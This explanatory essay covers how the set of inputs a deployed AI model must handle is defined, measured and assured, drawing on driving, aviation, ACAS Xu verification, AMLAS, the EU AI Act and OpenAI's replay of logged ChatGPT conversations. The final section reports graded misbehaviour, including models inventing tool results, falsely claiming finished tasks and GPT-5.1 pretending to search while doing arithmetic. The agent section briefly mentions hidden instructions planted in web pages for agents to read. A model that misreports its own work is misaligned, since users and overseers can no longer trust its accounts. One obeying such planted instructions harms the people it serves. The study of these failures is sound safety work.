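# Which inputs a deployed AI model must handle safely, and how to know what will arrive

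## What an input region is, and why testing does not settle it

An input region is the set of inputs on which an AI model must behave safely, or on which its developer claims it does. An input to a driverless car is the data from its cameras and other sensors at a given moment, and an input to a chatbot is the text of the conversation so far. Developers can test only a tiny part of what a model will later receive, so any claim that a model is safe depends on assumptions about which inputs matter and how often each will occur. These assumptions are hard to get right for any software, and harder for language models because users can type anything.

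In May 2024 Google began to show AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results for users across the United States. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post published after the launch went wrong, lists the tests the company ran before launch: red-teaming (testers trying to provoke failures), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live search traffic. After the launch, users typed "How many rocks should I eat?" The summary cited geologists at UC Berkeley and recommended "at least one small rock per day", as quoted in The Journal (2024). The advice came from an article by the satirical site The Onion that a geological software company had republished. Many of the absurd screenshots circulating that week were fakes, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that this answer was real.

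Google said that practically no one had asked that question before the screenshots spread. A sample of typical queries therefore had almost no chance of containing it, and a red-teamer would have had to think of it. The company also reported that it found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed a summary. That figure counts each distinct query once, however many people type it, and it counts only policy violations, which are a narrower category than wrong answers. It can therefore be low even if users saw bad advice much more often.

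### Regions, distributions and guarantees

The input space is everything a model could possibly receive, and the input region is the part of it for which someone demands or claims safe behaviour. The deployment distribution gives the frequency with which each input arrives once the model is in use. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses it to write the probability of failure on the next input as a sum over all inputs:

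P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. (For a model that answers the same input differently from one run to the next, F(x) becomes the chance of failure on x.)

This sum depends on the combined weight of the failing inputs, not on how many there are. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. Red-teaming and difficult benchmarks are good at finding failures for engineers to repair, but the number of failures found is a poor guide to how often users will meet one.

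An average-case guarantee bounds the sum for a stated distribution. For instance, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output stays within safe limits, given the distribution of its inputs. A worst-case guarantee does not depend on the weights and requires F(x) = 0 for every x in a stated set. In formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically how a network behaves, that set is often a small neighbourhood of one known input. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines it as all x that differ from a given x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. For a photograph, the set contains every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. A proof over such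 a set covers an enormous number of images that look nearly the same.

Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold. A worst-case proof needs no such assumptions, but it covers only the inputs in its set. So neither kind of claim means much until someone states its domain, which *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats as part of the claim rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

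### Why nobody can list the inputs

The most direct way to state a domain would be to list its members. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts exactly 20 tokens long, which is about one sentence. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, sending each of these prompts once would take around 10⁸⁸ years.

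Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts would remain. Real prompts are also much longer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000.

A region therefore has to be specified by a description, a rule that places any given input inside or outside it. Some inputs are easy to place outside, such as a cake recipe sent to a chatbot for troubleshooting internet connections, an example from *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024). Describing what lies inside is harder. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) consider a single road intersection. Engineers can name its traffic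 lights, signs, lanes and road users, but a camera also picks up the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. At the level of pixels, the combinations are practically infinite, so any usable description is coarse and groups many unlike images together.

Testing a few images under a heading is evidence about the rest only if the model responds to all of them similarly, and neural networks often do not. Abrecht and colleagues cite a case in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey and a neural network detected a person.

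### How inputs change after the test

Even if a developer tested a representative sample of everything users send today, the results would become outdated because of distribution shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use come to differ from those it was trained or tested on.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes but the right response to each input does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The mix also changes quickly for language models. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's token volume in early 2025 to more than half late that year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, over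 half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. A failure rate measured on the old mix goes out of date even if the model's answer to every prompt stays the same.

The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. Someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug types the same words before and after a regulator lowers the limit. A related problem arises when something new appears for which the model has no category, as happened with electric scooters and driverless cars. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, and that a detector would generally class the rider as a pedestrian.

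Users also adapt to the system. Google observed that people with access to AI summaries began to ask longer and more complex questions, ones they knew the search engine could now help with. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The release itself causes this shift, so testers cannot fully see it in traffic from before the release.

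Finally, someone may choose inputs to make the model fail. Google saw nonsensical searches "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". In Zhao's sum, P(x) then depends on F(x), because inputs that break the model become more likely to arrive. An attacker can send such a prompt as soon as they find it, even if ordinary users would almost never send it. A developer therefore can't use past frequencies to predict these inputs and needs a threat model, a statement of which inputs an attacker can produce.

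### Four sets of inputs that are easy to confuse

When people say a model is "within its domain," they may mean any of four sets of inputs: those within the declared conditions of use, those the training data cover, those the model handles correctly, or those that arrive in deployment.

The declared conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are written in a document that anyone can read. The coverage of the training data has no sharp edge. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% at the mildest setting to 80%, 55% and 38%. There was no step at which the pictures clearly stopped resembling the training set. The paper uses "model scope" for the set of inputs that a model gets right. This set is exactly defined, but nobody can map it in full,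 because that would require the right answer to every possible input. The inputs that arrive in deployment depend on users and on the world.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, worked with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their declared conditions include clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft inside a cone of permitted positions and angles that starts 3 nautical miles out. They found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64%, lay inside the cone, so the data included many images outside the declared conditions. It is just as common for the declared conditions to include inputs that the training data barely covers. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a road sign that falls within a car's declared conditions but appears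 in hardly any training images.

A model can also be right on inputs outside its coverage and wrong on inputs within it. At the second brightness setting in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the photographs differed visibly from the training images, yet the classifier was right on four out of five. It was also wrong on some that looked entirely ordinary. An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, is therefore a reason to suspect an error, but not proof of one. Declared conditions do not reliably predict correctness either. The runway network made errors inside the cone and got most images outside it right.

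The inputs that arrive may fall outside the declared conditions, the training data, or the set the model handles correctly. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese road sign, and an owner may import a car designed for American roads into Britain. Both examples, from Hodge and colleagues, lie outside the declared conditions. The scooter rider may be inside the declared conditions but missing from the training data. Two customers can run the same program while only one of them keeps sending the inputs on which it fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) recommends that a system admit an input only if it is both within the defined input space and consistent with the distribution considered in training. The model may still get an input wrong even if it passes both checks.

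### Splitting the failure rate

Draw a boundary anywhere in the input space. Every input that arrives falls on one side of it or the other, so Zhao's sum splits into a sum over the inputs inside and a sum over the inputs outside. Each part equals the share of traffic on that side multiplied by the average failure rate there. Hence:

total failure rate = (share inside × failure rate inside) + (share outside × failure rate outside)

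The same step works with more than two parts. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) divide the inputs into separate groups, multiply each group's share of the inputs by its failure rate, and add the results. In their case study, models read hazard warnings from European Chemicals Agency web pages. The weakest model made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one warning and 30 errors in 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of the substances that arrive have several warnings, as the study assumes, those counts imply a failure rate of about 34%. For a user who sees several warnings on only 20% of substances, the rate is about 9%. The percentages are rough because the study covered only nine substances, but the fourfold gap between the two users comes from the mix alone.

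Suppose a model fails on one input in a million inside its region and one in a hundred outside it, and 0.1% of inputs come from outside. Inside inputs contribute 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1 failure per million inputs overall, and outside inputs contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 per million. The total is about 11 per million, with about 90% coming from that 0.1% of inputs. A developer who tested only inside the region, even perfectly, would report one failure per million and underestimate the overall rate by a factor of about eleven. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a model with these invented rates would fail about 27,500 times a day, including about 25,000 times on outside inputs.

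Testing inside the region does not measure the share of inputs that fall outside it or the failure rate on those inputs. The share depends on people who have not used the model yet, and the failure rate depends on inputs that nobody has described. The formula also counts all failures equally. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare, severe events can matter as much for safety as frequent, mild ones, so if failures outside the region are also more severe, 90% understates their share of the harm.

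In the runway experiment, however, most failures came from inside the declared conditions. The results that Dario and colleagues give for their 2,212 ordinary test images imply that 20.5% lay outside the landing cone. The network failed on about 22% of those and about 20% of the images inside, by a strict standard that required the predicted outline of the runway to overlap closely with the true one. The formula then gives an overall failure rate of 0.795 × 0.196 + 0.205 × 0.224, or about 0.20. More than three quarters of the failures were inside the cone, so refusing every image from outside it would have prevented less than a quarter of them. When the researchers added heavy visual noise to the same images, the failure rate rose to 82%, although the recorded position and angle of the aircraft had not changed. A boundary is worth drawing where the failure rates on its two sides differ, and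 for this network image quality separated good cases from bad far better than position did.

Each term in the formula is a place to intervene. Developers can get to know the inside and assure the model there, either by writing down the conditions of use or by sampling real traffic to learn what the region ought to contain. They can shrink the outside share by restricting use, or catch outside inputs as they arrive and hand them to a fallback. Or they can try to make the model safe on the outside as well. In the invented example, the effects per million inputs are these:

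| Change | Failures inside | Failures outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Remove every failure inside | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Catch nine in ten outside inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the failure rate outside tenfold | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows have the same total only while the outside share stays at 0.1%. If that share grows to 1%, because users adapt or a new market opens, both totals rise to about 11. If the failure rate were as low outside as inside, the total would stay at one in a million whatever the mix.

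## Describing the conditions of use first and assuring the model inside them

Safety engineers begin with the conditions of use. A lift carries a plate stating its maximum load, and an inspector can test the lift against that number. Without the plate, nobody could say whether a lift that failed under two tonnes was unsafe or overloaded. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer can likewise claim safety for a model only in a particular system and environment, with particular hazards present. A detector that misses one stop sign in a hundred might be acceptable in a delivery robot moving at walking pace but not in a car.

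In terms of the failure-rate formula, these engineers try to lower the failure rate inside the region and rely on restrictions on use to keep the share of inputs that fall outside it small. They want the conditions of use described before training starts, because the description determines which data developers collect and which test results count as evidence.

### Writing the conditions down

The term operational design domain, or ODD, comes from the car industry. SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is specifically designed to function. These include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Because the definition depends on what the designers intended, a country lane is outside the ODD of a system designed for motorways,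 even if the system happens to work there.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a shared vocabulary for these conditions. It groups them under three main headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, dust and light), and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle's own motion). For each condition, the engineer states whether the system may operate in it and within what limits. The ODD of a small shuttle might allow daylight, light rain and roads with a limit of 30 km/h, and exclude roundabouts. Waymo's driverless taxis run under declared conditions of this general kind.

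Limits on single parameters are not enough, because the parameters interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's smallest possible turning radius, which depends on its speed. The limits alone describe a box of allowed values, and the relations between parameters rule out parts of it. Engineers can often read the limits off a specification, but the relations are much harder to write down in advance, especially when they involve something as complex as weather.

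*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts with an operational domain for the whole aircraft, which covers all the foreseeable conditions in which it must work. Engineers then allocate parts of that domain to each subsystem. The machine-learning constituent, at the bottom of this hierarchy, consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The constituent and each model inside it have their own ODDs.

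Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a constituent used during take-off. Its ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model's ODD to altitudes of zero and up. When an aircraft takes off from an airport below sea level, such as Amsterdam's Schiphol, the input is outside the model's ODD but inside the constituent's, so another part of the constituent has to handle it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so unless the designers meant to exclude them, the constituent's speed limit is too low and they will have to raise it to about 0.5 after experience in service.

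The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same layers in its guidance on AI. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, explains that developers write a concept of operations, an operational domain for the system, and a separate ODD for the machine-learning constituent. This ODD then governs their data. EASA specifies some properties these documents must have but no format or method for writing them, so Werner proposes a table based on ISO 34503.

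EASA has not yet turned this guidance into final rules. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency still had to respond to those comments as of 10 September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA is also revising the guidance itself, and took comments until 12 August 2026 on a new draft that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

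### From the description to a safety argument

To assure a model's safety, developers still have to turn the written ODD into requirements on the data and the model, and then show that the model meets them. Paterson and colleagues set out a six-stage method for this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), and apply it to a camera-based detector of stop signs on British roads.

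In the first stage, engineers turn a requirement on the car into one on the detector. They decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide by the number of signs a car passes in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so they can work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. In the example, the detector must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

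In the second stage, engineers restate these requirements in terms that a machine-learning team can measure. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones. They also require the model to reach that score across a list of conditions drawn from the operating environment:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
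| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Sign obscured | not at all, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | none, minor, severe |

The third stage concerns data. One requirement in the example is that the data include every viable combination of these conditions. Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, not counting different types of sign, road or background. Some are impossible or very unlikely, but many of the rest will be rare in any collection of real driving footage. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They also find that their images come from Germany, so they have to remove signs that do not appear on British roads. Someone who checked only the detector's average accuracy might have missed both problems.

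Kaakai and colleagues classify data more finely, by its position relative to an ODD. The table applies their classification to the take-off model, whose ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 15,000 feet. The nominal, inlier and novelty examples are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correctly recorded | Mach 0.2 at 3,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
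| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the ODD, where limits meet | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 6,000 metres entered as 6,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside as written, but outside if the ODD had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.2 at 3,000 feet with ice on the wings |

The model must behave correctly on the nominal data, the edge cases and the feasible corner cases. The other categories are anomalies, and a range check on speed and altitude will catch only the outliers among them. Inliers and novelties satisfy every written condition, so comparing the data with the ODD will not reveal them. Engineers need another source of information, such as a second sensor or a person who knows about icing.

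Training is the fourth stage of AMLAS. The developers start from a network already trained to detect objects for an autonomous truck, train many candidates, and choose one that balances missed signs against false detections. They record each choice and the reason for it, because the safety argument will refer to these records.

In the fifth stage, they verify the chosen model on data that the development team has not used. They deliberately include more difficult cases than would occur in use, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The resulting score would therefore estimate the failure rate in use only if each condition were weighted by how often it occurs. Kaakai and colleagues allow for this weighting by letting an ODD include a parameter's distribution as well as its range, where relevant.

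The final stage covers deployment. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may make the detector worse. The engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. They also record their assumptions about the inputs the model will receive and plan how to detect when those assumptions fail, usually with runtime monitors.

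All this work produces a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Its top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones about the data, training, tests and deployment until each is supported by a document or a test result. Every claim also refers to the description of the environment. If that description is wrong, the argument does not support the claim about the real car, even if every test result is accurate.

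This has already happened with a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying it revealed a hazard the designers had not listed, in which the system correctly classifies a sample as cancerous but marks too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to revise the original hazard analysis. Others have used AMLAS on a sepsis treatment adviser, an emergency braking system for cars and a wildfire alert system. These cases are good evidence that teams can apply the method to real products, but they do not measure whether it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples and do not extend it to large language models.

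### A region that engineers can write exactly

A description of the conditions of use is much easier to apply to a model when the network receives the same numbers that engineers use to describe those conditions. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small neural networks, each of which takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

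Suppose another aircraft is straight ahead, close, and flying towards one's own. The network should not then advise "clear of conflict". Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, state this situation as a box with a range for each input:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead |
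| Its relative heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

The box contains infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing could cover it. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, instead searches for a counterexample, an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Each network contains 300 units that either pass on their input or output zero. Once the program fixes which units do which, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a standard algorithm can determine whether they have a solution. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, ways to fix the units, far too many to try. Reluplex avoids most of them by fixing units only when it has to and by ruling out large groups of combinations together.

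Reluplex found that no counterexample to this property existed in any of the 42 networks the researchers checked for it. That is a worst-case guarantee over the whole box. For some other properties, Reluplex returned a specific input that violated the property, which engineers can use to examine and repair the network.

The guarantee is narrow, however. The box takes up about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range, which extends to distances of about 60,000 feet, all angles and a wide range of speeds. Engineers need many properties to cover the situations that matter, and for much of that range it is hard to state a simple rule that the right advisory must satisfy. The proof also covers only the network's output. Whether the two aircraft avoid each other depends on what the system advises instead and how both aircraft then move.

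### Why an image has no such box

A frame from a standard high-definition camera contains 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. Having so many inputs makes verification harder, but the more basic problem is that no single number means anything by itself. An ACAS Xu input is a distance or a speed, whereas a value in a camera frame might be the amount of red at one point, which can be high or low whether or not the frame contains a stop sign.

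Suppose an engineer tries to draw the smallest box that contains all images of stop signs. A pixel may have a value near 0 in a photograph taken at dusk and near 255 in one taken in strong sun, so the box has to include both values and everything between. After enough photographs, the same is true of nearly every pixel. The box then contains almost every possible image, including pictures of cats and random noise, and no useful property holds over all of them.

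Engineers can still verify smaller regions, such as a tiny neighbourhood around a known image. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert, which combines the network with a mathematical model of fog. For each image in the verification set, it can establish that no fog below a certain density will change the classification. The region for each image is then a range of fog densities, which a person can understand. But the result covers only those images and the kind of fog that the mathematical model describes. Paterson and colleagues also note that formal methods do not yet scale to networks as large as many of those used in industry.

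The gap between descriptions and arrays is also an objection to ODDs in general. An ODD may include "light rain", but the network receives an array of numbers, and two arrays that both fit that description can lead to very different outputs. The runway network that Dario and colleagues studied failed far more often on noisy images, although the landing cone did not distinguish them from clean ones.

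Engineers can reply that the cone was missing a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues include brightness, contrast and blur among the conditions an ODD for an optical sensor may specify, and noise could be another. In their terms, the noisy images are novelties, and the remedy is to extend the description. Engineers can also point out that AMLAS requires varied data and separate tests because the model may not treat all images in a category alike. The people who run a system also need conditions they can observe. A dispatcher can keep cars off the road when it snows but can do little with a warning that the pixel values are unusual.

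This is a good reason to have an ODD, but it doesn't show that any particular one is complete. Engineers can add a missing parameter only once they have thought of it, often because something has gone wrong. Paterson and colleagues say that a complete description of the environment is particularly hard to write for systems that operate in the open world, and that how to assure completeness is still a research question.

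### Deriving the conditions from data

Another response is to derive the region from records of actual operation, which might reveal relations between parameters that experts would not think to write down. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a method for this in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. Sort the records into those that belong in the ODD and those known to lie outside it, and set aside some of the inside records for later.
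2. Merge records that are too close together for the recording equipment to distinguish. Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor point.
3. Place a bell-shaped function on each anchor. Its value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. It is wider where anchors are close together and narrower around isolated ones.
4. Combine the functions into one score for any condition x, using α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)), where αᵢ(x) is the value contributed by anchor i.
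5. Check the score of each record known to lie outside. If it is too high, shrink the function that contributes most to it, and repeat until all these scores are low enough.
6. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold, so that only a chosen share of future inside records should fall below it. A condition counts as inside if its score reaches the threshold.

If two anchors contribute 0.6 and 0.5 to some condition and the others contribute nothing, its score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The score rises when several recorded conditions are nearby. A convex hull, which is a surface stretched around all the records, is simpler but also encloses any holes in the data. When the researchers excluded a region of collision-avoidance data, the convex hull wrongly admitted 55% of test points from it. Their method admitted 4%, and about 0.6% once they supplied points from the region as records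 known to be outside.

The main test used two experimental parts of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. One part gives vertical advice and the other horizontal. The correct region was already known for both, so the researchers could check their derived region against it. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then drew a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the region were correct. However, with a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, the derived region included only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

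The 10% target applies to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones. The test points covered much more of the permitted region, including large parts with no recorded conditions. It is safer for the system to refuse valid conditions than to accept invalid ones, but an aircraft that treated half of its permitted conditions as forbidden would not be very useful, and pilots might learn to ignore the warnings.

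Christensen and colleagues state that their method finds where operational data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. If the records contain an unsafe condition that nobody has labelled, the derived ODD will include it. They did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use. In a sparse artificial example with five parameters, the result depended heavily on the width of the functions. At a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was at most 3% with the default width and up to 59% with a narrower one. Someone must choose the parameters first, so the method cannot find the missing ice or visual noise unless the records already include measurements of them. The method is probably most useful as a check on an ODD that experts have written.

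### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

These examples all concern systems with one job. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of a runway or a road type, and its developers advertise the range of things it can do. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes using ODDs for such models anyway. As with cars, assessors cannot work out a system's hazards until they know what it is for, so they should assess a model in a concrete application.

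Describing the conditions of use first works well for some products. A company that uses a language model to answer questions about its own broadband service can state the language, topics and customers, and can block many requests outside those limits. This is less helpful for the developer of the underlying model, who sells it to thousands of such companies and directly to the public. The conditions that matter are also hard to observe. A car can measure rain, but a nurse and a person in crisis may ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in identical words, and the safe answer depends on which of them is asking.

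Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, receive much of their input from other programs. Engineers usually handle chains of components with assume-guarantee contracts. Each component guarantees something about its output as long as its input satisfies stated assumptions, and the chain is sound if each guarantee implies the next component's assumptions. Paterson and colleagues cite earlier work that applies such contracts to machine-learning components. For a travel agent built on a language model, a flight database could guarantee that every price is a positive number in euros, and a few lines of code could check this. The agent also has to assume that the web pages it reads contain no hidden instructions aimed at it. The contract makes this assumption explicit, but no website guarantees it and there is no simple check for it, so someone still has to find a way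 to make it true.

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this idea into law. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. This is the closest legal equivalent of an ODD. It covers whatever the provider has written in instructions, technical documents and sales materials, so an advertisement can widen the range of conditions under which the provider has to assure the system. CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers* explains that training and test data for high-risk systems, such as those that affect employment or education, must be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose, which is close to what the data stage of AMLAS requires.

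The Act also requires providers to anticipate some uses outside the declared region, as Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. An ODD by itself imposes no such duty. The Act calls these uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that this definition does not say whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the intention, though the definition of intended purpose seems to give that role to the provider. It is harder to decide how much a provider should have foreseen. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether a provider should have foreseen that someone would ask a search engine how many rocks to eat.

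Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start dates, as amended in 2026, as 2 December 2027 for the rules on high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for those on high-risk AI built into regulated products. The rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act's bans on certain practices and its requirements on transparency and AI literacy also apply. In aviation, EASA presents its first proposed rules as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the ODD may become part of how aircraft makers meet them.

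The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent developers of general-purpose models from avoiding the high-risk duties just by naming no particular use. The draft was published for consultation in May and is not binding. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A provider that wants a narrower range of uses would have to describe the limits clearly and repeat them in everything it publishes about the product.

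## Sampling real use to predict what a new model will meet

A developer who cannot describe a system's inputs can collect them. The logs of a product already in use contain misspelt questions, half-finished thoughts and odd combinations of topics that no engineer would think to list, in roughly the proportions people send them. Similarly, a camera that has recorded a thousand landings has recorded some noisy images, even if nobody listed noise as a parameter. By testing on a random sample of such records, a developer can estimate the total in Zhao's formula directly, without listing the possible inputs or defining their limits. The estimate stays accurate as long as future inputs resemble the recorded ones.

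Software engineers worked this way long before language models existed. John Musa and his colleagues developed the operational profile in 1987 so that tests would match the way people use a program, and in 1993 Musa explained how to build one. The developer looks at how customers used earlier versions, estimates how much they will use the new features, and checks the resulting profile with customers.

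Musa's profile assigns probabilities to operations rather than to single inputs. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* describes an operation as a major task that the system completes. Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a system that forwards telephone calls. A voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager has a probability of 0.18, an unanswered call to such a subscriber has 0.17, and a fax has 0.15. A team with time for 1,000 tests would therefore run about 180 tests of the first operation, 170 of the second and 150 of the third. The share of tests that fail then estimates the share of operations that will fail for customers.

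The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes usage models, which engineers can build when the order of events matters. To build one, they list the states a system can be in and assign a probability to each permitted move between states. A random walk through the model produces a realistic session.

Both methods need a list, either of operations or of states, and a chatbot has too many possible conversations to list. But a company with millions of logged conversations can draw its tests directly from the logs, without first modeling how people use the chatbot.

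### Replaying old conversations to a new model

OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
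3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and measure how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a cover letter and then asked it to mention a qualification she does not have. The simulation keeps both requests and the old model's draft of the letter, and the new model answers the second request. The simulation stops there, without her next reply. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

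The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying information removed. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, other companies' use of the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore apply best to ordinary text conversations.

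Another model graded each final reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of them, "calculator hacking", appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

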